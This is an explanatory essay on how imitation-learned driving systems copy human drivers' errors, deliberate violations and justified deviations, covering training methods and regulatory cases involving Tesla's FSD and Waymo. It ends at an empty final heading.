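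Drivers may respond to harsher penalties as well as to cameras. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, studied a July 2022 increase in speeding penalties in Queensland, Australia. For driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, the fine rose from A$183 to A$431 and the licence penalty points from one to three. Among drivers caught at those speeds by fixed cameras, the share who reoffended within a year fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 34.8%. There was no comparable effect at other speeds, where fines rose but points did not.

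This suggests that some of the drivers had been choosing to speed, but it doesn't identify them. Someone who used to speed by accident might also respond to a harsher penalty by watching the speedometer more carefully.

### Five signals

These studies, together with the evidence on how people notice errors, suggest five signals that a developer could look for.

| Signal | What it helps to separate | When it fails |
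|---|---|---|
| Self-correction: the driver brakes just after passing the sign | Errors from deliberate violations | The driver never notices the error, or a violator brakes for a police car |
| Repetition: the same driver does it on most trips | Deliberate violations from one-off errors | A hidden sign causes the same error every day, or the record names the wrong driver |
| Response to enforcement: the driver complies only near cameras or police | Deliberate violations from errors | The driver doesn't know about the camera, or it reminds them of the limit |
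| Gaze: the driver looks at the sign and drives on | Errors from both kinds of intended departure | The driver looks at the sign without taking it in |
| Visible hazard: a child, an ambulance or an obstacle is in view | Justified deviations from deliberate violations | The recording leaves the hazard out, or the driver would have broken the rule anyway |

Repetition is hard to measure. In San Francisco, 65% of drivers cited by a speed camera did not get a second citation, according to Streetsblog California's *S.F. Advocates Mark One Year of Speed Cameras* (2026). They may have been violators whom the citation deterred, drivers who had not known the limit, or people who rarely pass a camera. In Queensland, car owners can name somebody else as the driver. Gauriot and Wisniewska found signs that, after the penalty points rose, more owners did so in cases where a mobile camera had caught the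 car and the photograph might not show who was driving. Two offences by one person can then appear in the records as one offence each by two people.

Drivers' response to enforcement is also an unreliable sign of intent while a camera is new. NYU's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* reports that cameras in New York typically took up to six months to become strongly effective. During that time, a deliberate violator who hasn't learned about the camera will speed past it just as someone unaware of the limit would.

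The signals are more convincing together. If a driver looks at the stop sign, rolls through on most days, but stops whenever a police car is parked nearby, the rolling is almost certainly deliberate. To collect this evidence, however, the developer needs to see the driver's eyes and follow the same person over many trips, which isn't possible with a drone filming a junction from above.

### Reasons outside the recording

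Justified deviations are the hardest to recognise. The ten drivers who followed the police officer's signal and the 620 who rolled through all saw the sign, meant to pass it and had nothing to correct afterwards, so gaze and self-correction can't separate the two groups. Repetition could be misleading, because a driver who passes the sign once in a hundred trips looks more like someone who made an error than a deliberate violator. The developer has to find the reason for the act, and the recording may not contain it.

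The studies in this area were not designed to find good reasons for breaking a rule. In the Dutch simulator, the pedestrians and cyclists stood still and the lessons included no staged emergencies, so learners rarely had such a reason. Khattak and colleagues have no category for justified deviations. Esterle and colleagues left out breakdowns, limited visibility and what drivers must do after an accident, all circumstances in which departing from the usual rules is more likely to be right. They also quote a German rule against driving so slowly as to impede traffic "without good reason". A computer can compare a car's speed with that of the cars around it, but this doesn't show the driver's reason, which might be a strange noise from a wheel or a passenger who feels sick.

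An analysis can miss a driver's reason for breaking a rule even when that reason was visible. Kurenkov and colleagues found that between 0.04% and 1.76% of the road users in their datasets crossed a solid line. Their measure gives the distance over the line, but not whether a parked van was in the way. They also cut their recordings into 11-second scenes, so a police officer who waved a car on 15 seconds before it crossed the line would not appear.

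Human drivers leave no record of their reasons, but self-driving cars could in principle keep one. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes a simulated traffic system in which monitors log violations, and a later review could also consider the vehicle's reasoning at the time.

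## What imitation learning copies from mixed demonstrations

A developer who cannot sort recordings by cause can still train a policy on all of them. Behavioural cloning scores best when the policy gives each action the same probability that it has in the recordings. That probability is a sum over the causes of what drivers did:

π(a | s) = Σ P(c | s) × P(a | s, c)

Here P(c | s) is how common cause c is in situation s, and P(a | s, c) is the probability that a driver acting from that cause takes action a. At the invented junction, the four causes are stopping as required, rolling through on purpose, missing the sign and following the officer. The probability of not stopping is therefore

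0.34 × 0 + 0.62 × 1 + 0.03 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.66

A car that samples its actions from the learned probabilities fails to stop in 66% of passes. If it always takes the most common action instead, it never stops, so it breaks the rule more often than the drivers it learned from.

If the recordings include the officer, the policy can treat the junction with and without an officer as two situations. All 10 drivers the officer waved on kept going, and so did 650 of the other 990 (65.7%).

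| Policy | Drives on with no officer there | Drives on when an officer waves |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, officer not recorded | 66% | 66% |
| Random choice, officer recorded | 65.7% | 100% |
| Commonest action, officer not recorded | 100% | 100% |
| Commonest action, officer recorded | 100% | 100% |

Recording the officer hardly changes how often the car breaks the rule, because the 620 deliberate violations are still in the data. But it lets the car learn what the officer's signal means, as far as ten examples allow. The policies in the last two rows respond correctly to the officer only because they never stop for anyone.

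Errors can disappear in this process if they are rare. Suppose nobody at the junction rolled through on purpose, and 960 drivers stopped, 30 missed the sign and 10 followed the officer. A policy that takes the most common action would always stop, so the 30 errors would have no effect. But if the recordings left out the officer, the policy would also stop while the officer was waving it on. Errors also have to be rare at the particular place. Where a hedge hides the sign and most drivers miss it, the most common action is to drive through, so the policy would do the same, even though nobody meant to break the rule.

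Many driving models output a speed or a path instead of choosing between actions, and developers often train them to minimise the squared difference from what the driver did. The output that minimises this error is the average of what drivers did in the same situation. If the 340 drivers who stop reach 0 km/h, the 30 who miss the sign pass at 40 km/h, and everyone else passes at 10 km/h, the average is 7.5 km/h, a speed at which nobody in the recordings crossed the line. *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues, 2021) describes such an averaging effect in a network trained on one person's motorway driving. The network reproduced the driver's main pattern but lost the quicker variations.

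Some researchers have tried to learn the parts of the mixture separately. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe a method that assumes a hidden variable selects one of several policies, such as an aggressive or a passive driver's. It looks for a variable that can be recovered from how the car moves. It might therefore separate the drivers who stop from those who don't, but it has little information for separating the 620 from the 10 if they move alike. It also draws the variable once for a whole trajectory, which suits a driving style better than a momentary slip.

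### When the driver knew more than the car

The officer is an example of an *imitation gap*, a difference between what the demonstrator could perceive and what the learner can. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of driving in fog. A car that learns from drivers in clear weather will copy their speed, but it should slow down in fog, and those drivers never had a reason to demonstrate slowing down.

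They first showed the effect in a 13-by-13 maze. The demonstrator always knew where the goal was and went straight there. A learner that could see only nearby squares needed to explore, but the demonstrations contained no exploring, so it never learned to. When demonstrator and learner saw the same amount, whether a lot or a little, cloning quickly found the best policy.

The researchers then trained simulated cars on 152,808 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and restricted what the cars could perceive. They compared cloning alone with cloning plus a small penalty for each moment the car overlapped another vehicle or was off the road. The table gives the share of test scenes in which the car did each of these at least once.

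| What the car perceives | Off the road: cloning | With penalties | Collision: cloning | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 7.78% | 6.69% | 22.24% | 21.17% |
| Only what is within 6 metres | 5.73% | 4.49% | 23.47% | 22.73% |
| Only what is within 4 metres | 7.18% | 4.28% | 24.30% | 24.25% |
| Other vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 7.96% | 6.85% | 23.00% | 21.70% |

These results are less clear than those from the maze. With cloning alone, the car with a narrower view collided more often but left the road less often than the car that perceived everything. The penalties also helped the car that perceived everything, so the improvement doesn't prove that a gap in perception was the problem. Grislain and colleagues reply that even this car lacked information the human driver had, such as the sound of horns.

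They also cite an earlier result that a learner always needs some prior information about the desired behaviour to overcome an imitation gap, so recording another million passes without the officer would not help. The penalties provide some of this information, but they cover only collisions and leaving the road, so a car would not learn from them when an officer's signal overrides a stop sign.

Conversely, a car's sensors may detect things in the driver's blind spot, as Grislain and colleagues point out. A roof camera may have clearly recorded the stop sign that 30 drivers missed. If so, the training data pair a visible stop sign with a driver who keeps going, just as they do for the 620 drivers who ignored it.

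Grislain and colleagues describe the failure of cloning under an imitation gap as a form of causal confounding, in which a hidden factor affects both what the demonstrator does and what the learner sees. This can lead to *causal confusion*, where the policy relies on something that accompanied the action but wasn't the reason for it, as Pomerleau's network relied on the ditch. If the officer waves a queue of cars through, a policy that can't see the officer may learn to keep going whenever the car in front does. It may even learn to rely on its own speed. In the recordings, a car still moving fast ten metres before the line almost always carries on, so a policy that brakes slightly late might treat its speed as a reason not to brake at all.

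In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) measured how much a driving model depends on seeing the condition for an action. They built simulated roads with 34 kinds of traffic sign and trained an imitation-based planner on trajectories that obeyed the signs. In 580 test drives, the planner complied with the sign 90.3% of the time. When they replayed the same scenes with the sign present but its meaning hidden from the planner, compliance fell to 28.9%. Compliance stayed at 100% for one pedestrian crossing sign, because the road markings and pedestrians gave the planner enough information.

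### Repairing the demonstrations

Most methods for imperfect demonstrations try to give bad examples less influence. The simplest way is to multiply each term of the cloning objective by a weight:

−Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

One option is for the developer to give more weight to better drivers, estimating each person's skill from evidence such as crashes or jerky steering. This should reduce errors that come from poor car control. It won't reliably reduce violations, because habitual violators can be skilled drivers. It also wouldn't help with the ten drivers who followed the officer, since nothing suggests that they drove better or worse than the rest.

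*Confidence scores* apply to individual examples. Suppose that an annotator gives each pass in which the driver stops a score of 0.9 and every other pass 0.1. The weighted share of passes without a stop is then

(660 × 0.1) / (660 × 0.1 + 340 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

That is much better than 66%, and a policy that takes the most common action would now always stop. Scores can therefore remove both errors and violations if the annotator recognises them. But an annotator who overlooks the officer will remove the justified deviations too. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) notes in its review of earlier methods that such scores usually require a separate, well-annotated dataset, which is hard to collect.

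One method in their review avoids the need for an annotator by deriving the weights from the model's own earlier predictions, so that it settles on the most common behaviour. This is risky when the most common behaviour is a violation. If each pass through the junction is weighted by the probability that the previous policy gave its action, the share of stops falls from 34% to 21% in the next round and 12% in the one after, and continues towards zero. The method would remove rare errors if most drivers were careful, but it removes the careful drivers here because most drivers don't stop.

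*Ranking* methods take demonstrations ordered from worse to better, learn a reward function that gives higher totals to the better ones, and train a policy to maximise it. The policy can continue the trend of improvement, so it may end up better than any demonstration. The behaviour this removes depends on how the developer ranks the demonstrations. A policy trained on drivers ranked by travel time will roll through faster than the 620 did, while one trained on a ranking by how often drivers stopped will learn to stop for the sign even when an officer waves it on.

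Developers can also train models on failures. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) mentions an earlier project that deliberately collected the ways a drone can crash and trained on good and bad flights together. But few errors and violations in traffic lead to a crash, so crashes are a poor label for most of them.

A newer approach trains the model on moments when a person takes over from it. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), the trained model drives until an expert intervenes. The developers store what happened before and after the takeover, fine-tune the model on these data, then let it practise by trial and error in a reconstruction of the scene, repeating the process over several rounds. This process could remove errors and violations that the model has copied, but only those the expert objects to. An expert who rolls through stop signs won't intervene when the car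 does the same. Takeovers can also add examples that the original recordings may lack, such as an expert following an officer's signal.

Chen and his co-authors try to repair bad examples instead of discarding them. Their method has four steps:

1. It trains one network to compress and reconstruct the recorded situations, and another to do the same for the actions.
2. It measures how isolated each compressed example is from similar ones, and marks the less isolated half as clean and the rest as noisy.
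3. It trains *diffusion models*, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data, on the clean half. One model restores a noisy action from its situation, and the other restores a noisy situation from its action.
4. It trains a policy on the clean and restored examples together.

This method improved on the others in every task tested, including robot arms, robot hands and simulated walking. The researchers added random noise to the data and assumed that at least half of the samples were normal. The 620 drivers who rolled through would probably pass as normal, because they are numerous and behave alike. The 30 who missed the sign at 40 km/h would stand out, so the method might well identify the errors. But if the clean examples contain stops and roll-throughs in the original proportions, it would replace about 65% of the errors with roll-throughs (620 in 960). Those drivers had meant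 to stop, so the repair would make their honest errors look like deliberate violations.

### Does one scale from bad to good suffice?

Skill estimates, confidence scores and rankings place demonstrations on a single scale from bad to good. Errors, violations and justified deviations arguably don't belong on one scale, because they differ in kind.

A single scale for drivers can't show that the same person is skilled, impatient and right to follow the officer. Comparisons between driving models suggest that these qualities don't always go together. Smirnova and colleagues ranked nine planners on how often they both obeyed the sign and reached their destination, then compared this with the usual measures of driving quality. The correlation was −0.20 with the standard driving score and −0.75 with efficiency, so the more efficient planners tended to do worse. The correlation with collision rate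 was −0.93, so planners that collided less tended to do better. Collision rate would therefore have predicted performance on signs quite well, while efficiency would have been misleading. However, nine planners are a small sample, and eight of them had no direct access to the signs.

A demonstrator's score may also be a poor guide to what a learner will pick up. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers changed how a simulated expert braked for pedestrians. The expert hit pedestrians as rarely as before, but policies trained on the new demonstrations hit them about a quarter as often as policies trained on the old ones.

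The objection is weaker against a scale for individual acts. Stopping at the sign can score high when nobody is directing traffic and low when an officer is waving drivers through, so one scale is enough to identify the right act if the score takes the officer into account. But a low score doesn't show what to do with the act. The 30 errors and the 620 violations would all score low, although only the errors were failed attempts to do something worth learning.

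### Adding rewards and rules

Instead of grading the demonstrations, a developer can tell the policy directly what counts as good or bad. Lu and his colleagues did this at Waymo in 2022 with more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their policy maximises

expected total reward + λ × average log π(a | s)

where the second term rewards agreement with the recorded drivers and λ sets how much that matters. The reward covered only distance from other vehicles and from the road edge. On the most difficult scenes, the combination reduced collisions and departures from the road by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. It would have done little about the 620 drivers at the quiet junction, because rolling through a stop sign without hitting anything costs no reward.

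Acerbo and colleagues had used a similar idea a year earlier, adding steep penalties to the imitation objective when a planned path came too close to the lane boundary or the car ahead. In their simulation, the car trained by plain cloning drifted out of the lane within seconds, while the one trained with penalties stayed in it. More recent systems often begin with imitation and continue with trial and error. In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this sequence limits what trial and error can achieve, because it starts from the policy that imitation produced. They instead train the two in parallel, and report that the resulting system could correct suboptimal behaviour by human experts.

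*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) adds explicit traffic rules to imitation learning. The researchers translated parts of the UK Highway Code into logic, covering safe speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Their model first imitates demonstrations, then generates four possible actions for each scene. A second model describes the scene in terms such as "wet road", a logic program determines which rules apply, and a simple simulation predicts where each action would take the car. An action scores +1 for each applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for each it breaks. The researchers average these scores, add a bonus of up to 0.05, and subtract the squared difference between the action and the demonstrator's. Training then favours the highest-scoring actions.

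When one rule applies, obeying it earns 2.05 points more than breaking it. The throttle setting runs from 0 to 1, so differing from the demonstrator's throttle loses at most 1 point. The rule therefore outweighs the demonstration whenever the two disagree only about throttle.

After imitation alone, the model kept to a safe speed on icy roads in only 43.6% of cases, and it never slowed as required when pedestrians had priority. With the best of three training methods, both figures rose to 100%, and overall compliance with the rules rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. Compliance on following distance improved by only a few percentage points, which the researchers attribute to the fact that this distance depends on what other vehicles do.

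Dagda and colleagues attribute the icy-road result to demonstrations that did not always comply with the rules. The demonstrator was a computer program in a driving simulator, so it had no motive for speeding on ice. The result supports the view that imitation copies a demonstrator's failings and that a rule can remove them, whatever their cause. It is weaker evidence about real driving. The researchers tested the model's predicted actions on stored images without letting it drive, and judged them with the same rules they had used in training.

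At the invented junction, a reward for stopping would remove the 620 violations and the 30 errors. It would also remove the 10 justified deviations, unless the developer had written an exception for police officers and the car could recognise one. Smirnova and colleagues' training data have the same limitation. They ran several rule-following programs on each simulated road and kept only drives that reached the destination without breaking the target rule. This raised the share of tests in which their planner obeyed the sign and arrived from 5.9% to 72.3%, but it also left the planner with no examples of a good reason to disobey a sign.

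Training a policy without human demonstrations doesn't teach it the rules either. In a separate experiment for *DriveZero*, researchers at the carmaker Xiaomi EV tested a policy that had learned by trial and error and received the state of the traffic lights as input. It ran a red light in 3.88% of scenes where the human driver had complied. Adding a reward for obeying the lights lowered this to 2.03%, but the policy's scores on the nuPlan benchmark also fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because the benchmark doesn't count red-light violations. A developer who chose between the two policies by benchmark score would pick the one that ran more red lights.

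### Forgiving whatever the human did

One way to allow for exceptions is to assume that a human driver who broke a rule had a reason. The driving benchmark NAVSIM does this. It simulates a model's planned path through a recorded scene and checks, among other things, whether the path stays in its lane and respects the traffic lights. If m is the path's score on a check, *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the corrected score as

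m̃ = 1 if the human driver scored 0 on the same check, and m otherwise

*DriveFuture* (2026) explains that the filter avoids false penalties due to "annotation noise or contextually necessary maneuvers". With annotation noise, the data are faulty and the driver did nothing wrong, whereas a necessary maneuver is a justified deviation. The filter also waives the penalty when the driver missed a red light or deliberately ran it. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the filter, acknowledges that it could hide important failures because human driving is "not always a gold standard for safety".

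The filter, first used in testing, has since been used in training too. Guo and co-authors examined the published training labels for GTRS-Dense, a model that scores 16,384 candidate paths in each scene and selects one. If the human driver failed a check, the program that wrote the labels marked every candidate as passing it. This happened in 12,576 of 103,288 scenes, or about 12%. The driver failed the lane-keeping check in 9,982 scenes, the traffic-light check in 2,156 and the driving-direction check in 876, with more than one failure in some scenes.

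Many of these drivers may have done nothing wrong. The lane-keeping check fails anyone who stays more than half a metre from the centre of the route for 20 time steps in a row, which a driver would often do to pass a parked van. In about half of the traffic-light cases, all 16,384 candidates had failed before the program changed the labels. Perhaps the car was already past the line, or the recorded state of the light was wrong. In the lane-keeping cases there was usually a choice, since the median number of failing candidates was 14,391, leaving about 2,000 that kept to the lane.

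The forgiveness affected what the model learned. Guo and colleagues tested how often it ranked a path that kept to the lane above one that didn't. In new scenes, the typical figure was 98% where the human had kept to the lane and 71% in comparable scenes where the human had not. Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers trained the model a little further with the original labels restored, its lane keeping improved by 2.5 to 3.5 points in scenes where the human had failed a check. But its plans became less consistent from one moment to the next, and its overall benchmark score did not clearly change.

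Restoring the labels only partly solves the problem, because it would again penalise a path that sensibly goes round a van. A developer could instead leave the lane-keeping check out of training for that scene, which Guo and colleagues also tried, but the model would then learn nothing about lanes from that scene. To teach the exception, the labels would have to pass paths that leave the lane just far enough to get round the van and fail those that go onto the pavement. Writing such labels requires knowing that the driver left the lane because of the van.

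## Traffic violations by deployed self-driving systems

When a self-driving car rolls through a stop sign, it may be copying human drivers, running a function its developer wrote to allow rolling stops, or failing to detect the sign. Depending on the cause, the developer would fix this by changing the training data, deleting the function, or improving the cameras or the software that interprets their images.

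Most of the public evidence concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and motorways, but a human driver has to supervise it and remains responsible. Tesla has renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving, according to *Q&A* (2026), a briefing from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC).

### Rolling stops by design

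In October 2020 Tesla released software that let some cars roll through all-way stops, which are junctions with a stop sign on every approach. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this. The car's settings had to allow it, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Visibility had to be good, with no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

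Somebody at Tesla chose these conditions, so the rolling stops were a deliberate violation by the company, not an accident of training or a failure to see the sign. The violation was more cautious than many that drivers commit, and the conditions kept the risk low, which counts towards proportionality. But a full stop would have added only a few seconds, so the function clearly fails the test of necessity.

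Tesla discussed the rolling-stop function twice in January 2022 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, then recalled 53,822 cars to disable it with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries caused by rolling stops, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

The recall report explains how the function worked but not why Tesla wanted it. Human driving habits may have been a reason, since many of the drivers Bicycle Colorado filmed didn't stop fully either.

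A year later Tesla recalled all 362,758 US vehicles with the test version of FSD. According to Fortune (2023), NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour included going straight from a turn-only lane and, again, failing to stop completely. Tesla had already begun disabling its rolling-stop function, so unless these incomplete stops happened before that update, they probably had another cause.

### The human driving that Tesla selects

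Tesla's *Article 39*, the safety case for European approval, describes the core of FSD as a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". It lists a good understanding of traffic rules and signals among the "natural emergent properties" of this learning. The network is supposed to learn the rules by imitating people who follow them. Because imitation also reproduces common violations, how well the network follows the rules depends heavily on whose driving Tesla uses.

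Some of Tesla's driving data comes from its Golden Manual Data Collection programme, in which trained operators drive the cars by hand to produce labelled examples. They have driven 1,953,566 miles in Europe, including 201,507 in Germany and 182,600 in the United Kingdom. Paid operators have an advantage as demonstrators because the company can tell them to obey every sign. If they comply, most rule-breaking in their recordings should be errors or justified deviations. Tesla calls the data high-quality, but that could mean smooth steering, strict obedience to the rules or both.

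Tesla also trains the network on critical situations that most drivers never meet. Two million miles of careful driving would contain few of these, so Tesla presumably gets many of them from other sources, such as the cars of customers who were not trying to set an example.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD, covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. It began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) breaks most of them down by type. Some reports allege several failures, so the rows overlap.

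| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Manufacturer's crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on at a red light, not stopping fully or misreading the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering or trying to enter an opposing lane, or crossing double yellow lines | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction. A driver who runs a light to save time doesn't usually stop first, so the software more likely misread the signal, perhaps by responding to a green light for another lane. Several incidents also happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the place was confusing, as with the few British railway signals that train drivers repeatedly passed when they should have stopped.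 NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told the company that by 3 December 2025 it had 80 reports, made up of 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. The number of violations could be smaller if several reports describe the same incident, or much larger because many drivers presumably brake and never complain. The investigation was still running in March 2026, according to Electrek.

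That month NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation into FSD crashes in sun glare, fog and similar conditions. The investigation by then covered nine incidents and one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that FSD failed to detect that its view had deteriorated and did not properly warn the driver. These crashes are much clearer cases of failed perception than most of the red-light reports.

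A fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, is harder to diagnose. A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's own data confirmed driver assistance was on, but that doesn't show whether the system had detected the sign.

### Speeding with the traffic

Tesla asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic was faster. Its European software has a "Contextual Max Speed" function, which adjusts to the flow of traffic, and a "Speed Offset" function, which lets the driver set a margin above the limit (Claims Journal, *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns*, 2026).

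Tesla designed this speeding, but it can also involve copying. A car that matches the speed of the traffic around it will speed when nearby drivers do, even if every driver in its training data kept to the limit.

In an April 2026 letter to the EU's committee on motor vehicles, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against FSD unless Tesla removed the ability to speed, because "allowing automated systems to systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine the law and the safety benefits of automation. Sweden's transport agency was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla allowed speeding, according to newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads (update)*. Finnish officials questioned hands-free driving on icy roads with an 80 km/h limit, and Norway wants to ban the term "Self-Driving" for the system. Denmark and Estonia approved FSD, and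 officials in both countries stress that the driver remains responsible.

Tesla defends the speeding with a study of 708 randomly selected moments when its European test cars were above the detected limit and had other vehicles close by. Excluding very slow traffic left 680 moments. In 668 of them, the Tesla was no faster than the median vehicle around it, and in the other 12 it was no faster than the fastest. This is decent evidence that FSD goes with the traffic. But because the study includes only moments when the car was already speeding near other vehicles, it can't show how often FSD speeds or what it does on an empty road.

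Tesla also says the function corrects for limits that the software has detected wrongly, which would be a good reason to exceed a detected limit. However, the criteria for choosing the 708 moments did not separate wrongly detected limits from correct ones, so an unknown share of the cars were simply speeding.

### Three explanations for 44 km/h

In July 2026 the Belgian group johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD for three days over about 400 km. *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), the group's report, states that in the Brussels region the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested and averaged 44 km/h on those stretches. In residential zones, it exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 42% of the cases examined. The group cites the World Health Organization's estimate that a collision at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to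 kill a pedestrian as one at 30 km/h.

The car's display showed the group part of what went wrong. The software often recognised the 30 km/h sign but then displayed a limit of 50. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the car showed a wrong limit in 90% of the zones and did not show the correct limit in any of six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists. The car repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists there anyway, and the supervising driver had to abort several attempts.

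Even with the display, at least three explanations fit an average of 44 km/h:

- The software used the wrong limit. At 44 the car was comfortably below the 50 on its display.
- Tesla's margin allowed it. FSD in Europe could then exceed the limit by up to 50%, and 30 × 1.5 = 45 km/h.
- The car copied people. If human drivers do about 44 in these streets, the network may have learned this in training or matched the traffic at the time.

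The display supports the explanation that the system used the wrong limit. The average speed was also higher where traffic flowed freely. If it exceeded 45 there, a margin over the correct limit can't fully explain it.

*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's request to cut the margin from 50% to 10%. In a 30 km/h zone, the new margin allows 33 km/h if the software uses the right limit, but 55 km/h if it uses a limit of 50. Repeating the Belgian test would therefore help show which limit the software had been using. If the car now kept to about 33 km/h, the software had probably been using the right limit, and the old margin had let it speed. If the car still did 44 km/h, the software was probably using the wrong limit.

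The Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD for Belgium, responded to the test by calling the software "a learning system" that adapts over time, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). More data might well help the software read Belgian signs, but it would not correct speeding copied from human drivers unless the drivers in the new data kept to the limit. The same article reports that johanna.be also found FSD cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way to them early.

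### School zones

In the US, NHTSA received a petition on 23 September 2026, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a review on 9 October, covering about 1,000 vehicles. As of mid-October it had not decided whether to grant the petition and start a full investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

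The robotaxis could be speeding past schools because they copy human drivers, many of whom do the same, or because school-zone limits often apply only at certain hours, which makes them hard to read. In a 100-day road test of FSD described by the University of Queensland (2026), the people in the car had to intervene more than 90% of the time at such limits. Once, FSD obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after it had stopped applying. A system that had learned to speed from human drivers would be unlikely to slow down when it didn't have to, so this looks like a failure to work out when the limit was in force. However, the test used the supervised system in Australia, and the American robotaxis may fail for a different reason.

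### The case for approval

Tesla's safety case relies mainly on collision data. On North American roads, FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic density, time of day or driving difficulty, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. The figures are also for FSD with a human supervisor, who prevents some of its crashes.

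Collision rates are also a poor measure of violations. Tesla's cars broke the law by rolling through stop signs, though the company knew of no crashes that resulted.

Its tests on fixed routes in six European cities are more relevant. A car passed a test if it handled a junction, crossing or other feature without the safety driver taking over. The success rate was over 99% at junctions in general and in school zones, but only 97.5% at traffic lights and 92.9% at stop signs, where 191 of 2,707 tests failed. The low rate at stop signs could be because FSD learned from drivers who roll through them, or because it missed the signs. None of the tests ended in what Tesla calls a safety-critical event.

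RDW approved FSD in April 2026 after more than 18 months of assessment. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says the authority made more than 1,000 test runs of its own and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its data. RDW concluded that FSD is at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems because the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly. By the time of the explanation, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", and RDW had increased the required reporting from yearly to monthly.

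These are reasonable grounds for thinking an attentive driver with FSD is fairly safe, but they don't address Sweden's objection that a machine should not routinely break the speed limit, whatever its crash record.

Some regulators and researchers distrust Tesla's safety data. Regulators in Sweden, Germany and France have pointed out that the data come from American roads (newmobility.news, *Reuters*, 2026), and Norway's roads authority called the statistics "self-produced". Reuters asked eleven traffic-safety researchers about Tesla's claim that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers, and ten called the statistics misleading marketing (EVXL, *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds*, 2026).

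EU member states may vote on FSD on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the EU's population. If they reject it, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, according to Denmark's road authority.

### Waymo and school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, and separate software checks every planned path against traffic law. They have still failed to slow fully or stop for school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation into this in late 2025, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own several months later. Waymo also issued a recall over the failures.

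Copying could explain these incidents even if every driver in Waymo's recordings obeyed the law. Drivers routinely and lawfully pass stopped buses, delivery vans and parked cars. A stopped school bus with its lights flashing is a rare exception. A policy could learn to pass stopped vehicles and miss that exception, much as people misapply a familiar rule the first time it doesn't hold. The separate check should catch this, but only if the software recognises the bus's signals.

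Waymo has reportedly moved to more assertive driving as well. A car that is more likely to go around stopped vehicles might also be more likely to go around a school bus. But to show that the change caused the incidents, an investigator would need to compare the software from before and after the change in the same scenes.

### Records that would show the cause

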